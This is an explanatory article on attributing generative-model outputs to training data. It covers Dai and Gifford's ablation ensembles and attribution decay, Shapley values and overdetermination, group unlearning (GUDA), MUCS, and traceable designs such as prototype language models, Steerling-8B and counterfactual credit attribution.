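If removing the top-ranked instance leaves the output unchanged, the attribution method may have ranked the wrong instance first, or removing any single instance may have no effect. In the second case, every leave-one-out effect is zero, so a correct method scores all instances at zero, and any ranking it still produces reflects only noise.

Telling these two cases apart by retraining would take one training run per instance. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT avoid this with an image generator designed to let them remove any training image without retraining.

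### Removing an image by switching off parts of the model

Their generator is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. During training, software adds noise to a training image and the network learns to predict that noise.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, replace the single network with an ensemble, usually of 22 networks, each trained separately on a different but overlapping part of the data. At each step, the generator averages the networks' predictions. To see what it would have produced without a certain image, they switch off every network that trained on that image and generate again from the same noise.

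The remaining networks must still cover all the other images. Suppose there are four networks and each image goes to exactly two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six images can each go to a different pair.

| Image | Networks that train on it | Still on after removing image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
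| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

This works for any number of networks, as long as every image goes to the same number of networks and no two images go to the same set. With 22 networks, there are 705,432 possible sets of eleven. Dai and Gifford can also treat all pictures by one artist, or all photographs of one person, as a single source by sending them to the same networks.

The removal is exact for the networks themselves, but some of the ensembles work on compressed images and use Stable Diffusion's compression network, which may have been trained on the removed image. For photographs of faces, Dai and Gifford therefore also trained their own compression network on separate data.

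Removing an image in this way usually switches off half the ensemble. Even if the image had no influence, the average of 11 networks would differ a little from the average of 22, so the measured change probably overstates the image's effect. When all the changes are small, their sizes are also a poor guide to which image mattered most.

### Attribution decay

Let $y$ be a generated picture and $y_{-i}$ the picture that the ensemble produces from the same noise without source $i$. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single removal causes:

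$$r(y) = \max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i}),$$

where $d$ is a distance between pictures, such as the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.

The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The largest set in the 2024 version had 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The radius shrank as an inverse power of the size $N$ of the training set, roughly

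$$r \approx c\,N^{-a}$$

with positive constants $c$ and $a$, so every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

They tested several other explanations for the decline. To check whether it came from the ensembles, for example because networks trained on more data agree more closely with each other, they repeated the experiment at small scale with 1,282 separately trained models, and the decline remained. Because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, they also tried keeping the removed share constant, and the decline persisted. It also persisted with a fixed number of epochs, with text prompts or class labels, and under four measures of similarity.

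Keeping the share constant may be a weaker control than it seems. Removing a random 1% of 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 1 typically shifts their mean by about 0.003. Removing a random 1% of 100,000 such numbers typically shifts it by about 0.0003, because a larger random sample is more like the data that remain. If the removed images were a random mix, we would expect some decline for the same reason.

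A radius of exactly zero is rare. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble to generate black-and-white handwritten digits, with no greys, and divided its training data into 190 sources. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed. In colour pictures the changes become very small but are unlikely to vanish. Dai and Gifford extrapolate that with 100 million training images the radius would be about 7 for a 256-by-256-pixel picture, which they consider imperceptible. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of 0.016 per value. But 100 million images is about 600 times as many as they used in any experiment.

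An output could closely resemble a training image without depending on it. In the larger training sets, removing the image most similar to the output tended to change the output no more than removing any other image. One ensemble generated digits that closely matched some of its 8,192 training digits, but removing the training digit that matched an output made no visible difference to that output.

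The study covers only diffusion models, so the results may differ for GANs and language models. Diffusion models tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures even when their training data differ, but GANs may not. Unstable GAN training can also amplify the effect of one image. For a language model, the result would depend on whether the query is about the exact wording or the claim.

### From "no single image" to "no source"

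Dai argues that if an output doesn't change when a piece of data is missing, that piece did not affect it. If the same is true of every other piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. MIT makes the stronger claim that "the connection itself has disappeared". Gifford thinks this raises questions about fair use, whether such outputs can themselves be copyrighted, and how to compensate authors.

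The first step of the argument is open to an old objection. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it. The window would still have broken if you took away either stone alone, so by Dai's test neither stone affected it. But if nobody had thrown anything, the window would still be whole.

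Dai and Gifford (2024) list as a limitation that they did not remove several sources together. They conclude that unattributable pictures undermine leave-one-out analysis and that researchers need other approaches. This is more cautious than concluding that the pictures have no source.

The 14 unchanging digits may well be overdetermined. Dai and Gifford deleted exact duplicates from the training data, then divided the remaining 59,984 digits at random into the 190 sources, about 316 in each. Whichever source they removed, the other 189 probably still contained very similar digits.

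A model can copy a work even when removing any single training example would not change the result. Suppose a thousand websites each show a slightly different photograph of a famous painting, and a model reproduces the painting. Removing any one photograph would probably make no difference. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable pictures might get around existing copyright standards, because the model could have made them without access to any given piece of training data. But in this example the model did need access to at least one of the photographs.

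### Three copies of one sentence

Suppose a language model makes a certain claim if its training data contain at least one of three copies of a sentence, A, B and C, and does not make it otherwise. Let $V(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the set $S$ makes the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out effect of A, here the drop in $V$ when A is missing, is

$$V(\{A,B,C\}) - V(\{B,C\}) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

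and the effects of B and C are also 0. Removing any two copies has no effect either, but removing all three has an effect of 1.

The Shapley value averages a copy's contribution over all possible backgrounds. Copy A makes a difference only if neither of the others is there:

$$\phi_A = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1}{1} + \frac{0+0}{2} + \frac{0}{1}\right] = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The three terms correspond to backgrounds that contain none, one or both of the other copies. B and C also get one third each, so the values add up to the full effect. Adding unrelated documents to the training data doesn't change this, because those documents get a value of 0.

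The next table compares this case with three others.

| The model makes the claim if the data contain | Effect of removing one copy | Effect of removing all three | Shapley value of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one copy | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| at least two copies | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| all three copies | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| any text at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values distinguish a claim with redundant sources from a claim that has nothing to do with the sentence, while leave-one-out gives 0 for both. But the Shapley values are the same in the first three rows, so they don't show whether one copy would have been enough.

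An equal split can also be wrong. If B and C are reprints of A, they exist only because of A, and A's author might reasonably claim all the credit. The split is also easy to manipulate. Two publishers with one copy each get half the credit each, but if the second posts another copy, its share rises to two thirds.

Shapley values don't single out a prominent source either when there isn't one. With 10,000 copies, each gets a share of 0.0001. If a picture depends equally on 20,000 paintings in the same style, an artist who made 20 of them gets 0.1%. The objection from overdetermination therefore shows that such an output has a source in the training data, but it doesn't show that any single image stands out. A payment scheme could still divide money by these shares if someone could compute them.

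Nobody can train a large model on enough subsets of its data to find near-copies by comparing the results. If the copies are recognisable, it is much easier to find them with a text search and score them as one cluster.

### Facts and procedures in language models

For language models, the evidence comes from influence estimates instead of exact removal. Grosse and colleagues had already found that influence was spread over many training sequences. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Laura Ruis and colleagues, compares two kinds of question.

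The researchers sampled five million pretraining sequences and used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked the sequences by their influence on the steps the models wrote out for three kinds of simple mathematical problem, and separately by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions.

The factual answers relied on particular documents, while influence on the mathematical answers was spread over many documents that worked through similar problems. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general procedure from many examples of it, rather than retrieving solutions from the training data.

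This difference is plausible because a model can learn the year a small bridge opened only from text about that bridge, and there may be just a few such pages. But it can learn how to solve $3x + 4 = 19$ from any of thousands of worked solutions with other numbers. Removing one solution would change almost nothing, while removing them all might take away the skill. Overdetermination is therefore probably normal for skills. A text search would struggle to group these solutions because they share a method but may have few words in common.

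The study's scores are estimates that the researchers did not check by retraining the models without the documents. The sample also covers only part of the pretraining data, so it may have left out a page that answers one of the questions. The contrast with facts may also be less sharp than it looks, because accuracy fell so little when Yu and colleagues removed the examples that stated the facts.

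### Scoring whole groups

If removing single instances shows nothing, researchers can remove a whole group, such as every picture in one style. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the score of group $k$ for a generated picture $x$ as

$$s_k(x) = \ell(x;\theta) - \ell(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the full model, $\theta_{-k}$ are those of a model trained without the group, and $\ell$ is a lower bound on the log-probability that a diffusion model gives to the picture. A positive score means that the group made the picture more likely.

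For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, computing these scores by retraining took about 208 hours on one graphics processor. GUDA approximates each retrained model by unlearning, which means fine-tuning a copy of the full model until it behaves as if the group had been missing. The fine-tuning loss has two parts:

1. For a noisy image from the group, the copy learns to predict the noise as if the image had started out as one of the most similar images outside the group.
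2. For all other images, the copy learns to keep the predictions of the full model.

With text prompts, the first part works differently. Given a prompt for a dog in the style to be forgotten, the copy learns to respond as the full model would to a prompt for a dog in another style.

The table shows how often each method's top group matched the top group from retraining. The test used 2,048 generated pictures for CIFAR-10 and 320 for the art styles. DAS is a gradient method for diffusion models. Here, a group's score is the average of its members' scores.

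| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Art, 16 styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| DAS | 71.6% | not tested |
| Similarity (CLIP) | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Random choice | 10% | 6% |

Murata and colleagues argue that adding up instance scores fails for groups because their effects interact. GUDA's near tie with DAS only weakly supports this claim. GUDA's clear advantage is speed, since it took 2 hours and DAS took 35. Beyond the top group, the rankings agreed less well with those from retraining. For CIFAR-10, GUDA's top three groups included an average of 1.4 of the true top three, compared with 0.9 expected by chance.

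Matching the top group also doesn't show that the group mattered much. One of the 16 styles will always rank first, even if removing any of them would barely change the picture. The models "without" a style in the art test also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already trained on a huge number of pictures. Removing the Cubist pictures from the fine-tuning data does not remove whatever the model had earlier learned about Cubism.

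Removing a whole group can also change nothing if another group contains the same information. Suppose copies A and B of the sentence are on a newspaper's website and copy C is on a blog. If we group the data by website, removing either site has no effect because the other still has a copy. If we group it by text, all three copies are in one group, and removing that group has an effect of 1.

GUDA also requires each instance to belong to exactly one group, but a painting can be grouped by artist, style and century. Murata and colleagues tested a milder violation by moving 5% of each CIFAR-10 class into other classes, and agreement on the top group fell from 72.7% to 67.3%.

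Removing a larger group is more likely to change the output, but the result is less informative because every output depends on the training data as a whole. Someone who wants a particular answer could also keep redrawing the groups until removing one of them has an effect. It is therefore safer to define the groups before computing any scores and to compare each one with random groups of the same size.

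### How much has to go before a picture changes

Researchers can also choose a separate group of training images to remove for each generated picture. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony AI did this in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026). For each picture, they removed the 2% of training images that an attribution method ranked highest, which for CIFAR-10 is 1,000 of 50,000 images. They then retrained the diffusion model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same noise.

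Removing a random 40% of the data instead produced new pictures strikingly similar to the old ones. So if targeted removal changes the pictures, the amount of missing data alone is unlikely to explain it.

Their own method, MUCS, works backwards from the output, much like DABGO. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to do badly on the generated picture while continuing to train on the real data. It then ranks the training images by how much their loss rises in the copy, relative to their original loss.

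The table gives the probability that a picture changes more after targeted removal than after random removal. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The figures are averages over four similarity measures, with 120 generated pictures per dataset.

| Dataset | MUCS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| ArtBench-10 (paintings) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| COCO (captioned photographs) | 0.76 | 0.72 |

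These results don't show that removing 2% of the data is enough to change a picture. To save computation, Serrà and colleagues handled 20 pictures in each retraining run, removing the 2% chosen for every one of them. Together these removals took out up to 40% of the data, or about a third if the 20 selections overlapped only by chance. Images removed for the other 19 pictures may therefore have contributed to the change in each one.

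Serrà and colleagues chose 2% because it gave clear differences from random removal while leaving more than half of the data in place. They did not measure it as a threshold, and they note that the right amount would ideally depend on the dataset and on the picture.

Even so, 2% is a lot of data compared with what one person contributes. In Dai and Gifford's version of ArtBench, 50,000 pictures come from 2,108 artists, or about 24 each. Removing 2% of the pictures, or 1,000, is equivalent to removing everything contributed by about 42 average artists.

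## Building models whose outputs can be traced

The methods so far either retrain a model without some of its data or estimate the effect of doing so from a finished model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, argues that a finished model is the wrong place to start. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so a model need not build them from parts that a person could name, or respond sensibly when someone switches off a part. Methods that explain the finished model assume this kind of structure and try to recover it. Madsen and colleagues instead build it in during training.

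Their detailed objections mostly concern explanations by input words and internal concepts. Another objection is that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. This may not be a fault in instance attribution, because two models that learned the same fact from different pages should have different attributions.

Dai and Gifford made their image ensembles traceable by deciding in advance which networks would train on each image. There are also language models designed to be traceable.

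### Looking up neighbours during prediction

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined an ordinary language model with a search through stored text. For each position in the text, the software stores the vector with which the model represents the preceding words, along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and lets their next tokens vote. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

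$$p(y) = \lambda\,p_{\text{neighbours}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the neighbours give "1932" a probability of 0.8, and the model gives it 0.2. The mixed probability is $0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35$, so 57% of it comes from passages the software can list. The method lowered perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles by 2.9 points to 15.79, using neighbours from the model's own training data and no further training. It helped most with rare patterns such as facts.

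The other 43% in the example remains untraced because it comes from the model's parameters. The choice of neighbours is also untraced, since all the training data helped shape the vectors that determine which passages count as close. Deleting a passage from the store removes all of its contribution as a neighbour, but if the model also trained on that passage, its effect on the parameters remains.

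### A prediction made of prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, replace the stored passages with a few thousand learned vectors called prototypes. Their design, PRISM, has an ordinary GPT-style network up to the last step. There, the network has condensed the text so far into a vector $z$, and an output matrix $W$ turns $z$ into a logit for each token. PRISM splits this last step into parts:

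1. It computes the cosine similarity between $z$ and every prototype $p_i$, and sets negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the $k$ largest similarities as activations $a_i$.
3. It adds up the active prototypes, each multiplied by its activation, and calls whatever is left of $z$ the residual $r$.
4. It applies $W$ to each part, which gives the logits as a sum:

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} a_i\,(Wp_i).$$

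For example, let $z$ be $(3, 4)$ and let the prototypes be $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the prototypes contribute $(2.4, 0)$ and $(0, 3.2)$, and the residual is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the row of $W$ for the token "help" is $(1, 1)$, its logit of 7 splits into 2.4 and 3.2 from the prototypes and 1.4 from the residual. If the row for "glue" is $(1, -0.5)$, its logit of 1 splits into 2.4, −1.6 and 0.2. A prototype can therefore lower a token's logit even though the activations are never negative.

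Ley and colleagues give an example from a model trained on simple children's stories. The model has to continue a story in which a boy has learned that something broken "can be fixed with a little". Sixteen prototypes are active. One responds to common phrases and mainly raises the probability of "bit". Another, for practical actions, raises "help", "work" and "fix". A third raises "love", "care", "effort" and "creativity", and a fourth, for social support, raises "help", "love" and "patience". The software can show the training passages that activate each prototype most strongly, which for the third are passages about care, effort and creativity.

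The breakdown is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. The sum would still equal $Wz$ if random vectors replaced the prototypes, so exactness alone means little. Training makes the prototypes meaningful by adding three terms to the usual loss. The first penalises a large residual, the second pulls each prototype towards the closest token vector in the batch, and the third pulls each token vector towards its closest prototype.

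In the model trained on stories, adding the two pulling terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real token vector from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Without these terms, the strongest prototype before a mention of a cake favoured words such as "tiger" and "gorilla". With them, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". Removing the prototypes' contribution increased the loss by 8.1, while removing the residual increased it by 0.64, which still nearly doubles perplexity.

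Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to a finished model and fine-tuning it. The similarity reached at most 0.47, which supports the argument that this structure is hard to add after training.

### From a prototype to a training instance

A prototype is the centre of a neighbourhood rather than a copy of a training example. Ley and colleagues chose this design because a context in the training text has only one observed next token, although many others could have followed. Their biggest model has 16,384 prototypes, of which up to 32 are active at each position. Across ten billion training tokens, each prototype is therefore active at up to 20 million positions on average, and the passages displayed for it are only the closest few.

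They rank individual instances with an influence function restricted to the prototypes. At each training position, the gradient is zero for every inactive prototype, so the software can store a short record of the active ones and reuse it for each query. On a small model, this method was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC with the stored records and about twice as fast without them. Much of the gain therefore comes from preparing the corpus in advance, as TRAK and TrackStar also do. However, EK-FAC gradients compressed to the same size as these records preserved the original ranking less well.

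Ley and colleagues compared the rankings with EK-FAC's, which they do not treat as ground truth, and did not check them by retraining. The score also covers only how a training instance moved the prototypes, which make up less than 2% of the largest model's parameters.

### How PRISM compares with an ordinary model

The table compares models trained on the same ten billion tokens. The score is the average percentage of correct answers on seven standard tests.

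| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Score, ordinary | Score, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

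PRISM's test scores are close to the ordinary model's, but its perplexity is worse in every row. The even result at 1.6 billion parameters comes from a later run with different prototype settings. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the score the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. PRISM trained at 97% of the ordinary model's speed, so it adds little computation per training step.

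### Concepts in place of prototypes

Madsen and colleagues applied a similar design to a larger model, Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens and can fill in several at once. They first built a system that labelled 11 billion passages of training text with about 33,700 concepts, such as topics and tones. Before its output layer, Steerling-8B splits its internal vector into named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones that it discovers itself, and a residual. The logit of a token $y$ is then

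$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y,$$

where $k_i$ is the activation of a named concept and $K_i$ its vector, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for an unnamed concept, $\varepsilon$ is the residual, and $W_y$ contains the output weights for the token.

The concepts account for 88% of the total size of these terms. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. As with PRISM, the equation would hold even if most of the prediction came from the residual, so Madsen and colleagues train their model to avoid this. In a smaller test, leaving out the residual hurt performance enough that they kept it.

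The link to training data is looser than the link to concepts. Steerling-8B processes a passage of its output again and averages the resulting internal vectors. A small network converts this average to match the format of an index, which holds one vector for each of the 11 billion training passages. The software then returns the passages whose vectors are closest. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not causation. Their definition requires similarity within the model's own representations, but a separate embedding network produced the vectors in the index, so the method is close to an ordinary embedding search. When 1,000 stored passages were used as queries to test the index, 97% appeared among their own top ten results. This shows that compressing the index lost little information, but not that the results explain an output.

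Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. It scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. No ordinary model of the same size was trained on the same data, so it is uncertain how much the design reduces performance at this scale. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found a small reduction that did not grow with compute. The added parts make up 4% of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model, but 89% in a ten-million-parameter model. The design also requires labels for the entire training text, which an ordinary model doesn't need.

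### What an exact trace leaves out

A trace to a prototype gives that prototype's exact contribution to the last computation. If someone switches off the prototype for practical actions and holds everything else fixed, the logit of "help" falls by exactly the stated amount. Removing the training passages in that prototype's neighbourhood would have a different effect, because those passages also trained the layers below, and passages outside the neighbourhood helped determine where the prototype ended up.

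Tracing an output through its prototype can go wrong even when there are no layers below the prototypes. Suppose a model learns two prototypes from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising the total squared distance from each number to its closest prototype. One prototype settles at 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 6. For an input of 2, the model outputs the prototype at 2, and the trace gives credit to 1, 2 and 3 but not to 6.

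If we remove the 6 and train again, both prototypes can cover the remaining numbers. They settle at either 1.5 and 3 or 1 and 2.5. For the same input, the output is now 1.5 or 2.5. The 6 had no part in the original prediction, but it kept the second prototype away from the other numbers.

Language models have many more prototypes, so losing one passage would rarely move them this much. The problem is larger in the layers that compute $z$, which learned from every passage in the corpus. Concepts in Steerling-8B have the same limitation. By contrast, switching off networks in Dai and Gifford's ensembles does correspond to removing an image from the training data.

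### Guaranteeing credit for a whole text

A design could guarantee that the model credits every source that mattered, instead of showing how a prediction came about. Livni and colleagues proposed a criterion for this in 2024, called counterfactual credit attribution. In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) apply it to the documents a language model consults while answering, such as those in a search database, not to its training data. Applying the criterion to training would produce one fixed list of credits for the whole model, and they leave the combination of training and answering to future work.

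The model outputs a text and a list of credited documents. Let $P$ be the distribution of its outputs when it does not credit document $s$, and $Q$ the distribution when $s$ is missing from the database. The criterion requires, for every set $E$ of outputs,

$$P(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(E)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad Q(E)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(E)+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, the two distributions must be identical. A document that the model always credits is exempt, so a model can trivially pass by crediting everything. The criterion relaxes differential privacy, which would require the outputs to stay nearly the same whether or not the model credits the document.

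Cohen and Zhang show that the obvious approach, making the model give proper credit for each token and then combining the lists, can fail completely. In their counterexample, the model writes two letters. The first is "a" with a small probability, here 1%, and otherwise "b", whether or not the document is present. The table gives the results for the whole text.

| Text | With the document | Without it |
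|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5%, credited | never |
| ab | 0.5%, not credited | 1% |
| ba | 99%, credited | 99% |

Each step meets the criterion perfectly. After "a", the uncredited continuation is always "b", just as it would be without the document. After "b", the model always credits the document and is therefore exempt. But every uncredited whole text is "ab", whereas only 1% of texts would be "ab" if the model had not seen the document.

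Most of the failure comes from crediting the document after "b", where it changes nothing. If the model stopped crediting it there, "ab" would make up about 0.5% of uncredited texts, which is half the correct share rather than a hundred times the correct share.

The other approach adds credit to an existing model through a wrapper, which can sample tokens and query their probabilities but can't access the model's internals. The wrapper must leave the distribution of texts unchanged and credit documents about as rarely as the criterion allows. Cohen and Zhang prove that for texts of length $\ell$, this can take at least on the order of $2^\ell/(\ell\log\ell)$ queries.

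The proof hides a secret string of $\ell$ bits in the model. The model writes random bits, and the document affects only the last bit, if all the earlier ones match the secret. Finding the secret by querying the model takes about $2^\ell$ attempts, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 bits. A model with the least possible credit would credit the document with a fixed probability if the prompt is the beginning of the secret, and never otherwise, so one could use it to find the secret quickly, bit by bit. A fast wrapper that produced such a model would therefore solve a search problem that has no fast solution.

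Cohen and Zhang doubt the criterion because of the same construction. Suppose the document halves the probability of one text among $2^{\ell+1}$ and makes another more likely. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, the rarer text must keep its original share among the uncredited texts. This requires crediting the document for half of all texts, though it affected almost none of them.

The theorem assumes $\delta=0$, and a positive $\delta$ might allow the model to ignore such rare texts. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that crediting is slow for ordinary language models. A wrapper allowed to change the texts slightly could be faster, although Cohen and Zhang conjecture that very small changes would not help. Access to the model's internals can remove the difficulty, since in their example anyone who can read the secret can assign the credit immediately. The theorem doesn't apply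 to a model designed from the start to give credit, although the two-letter example shows that crediting each token properly is not enough.
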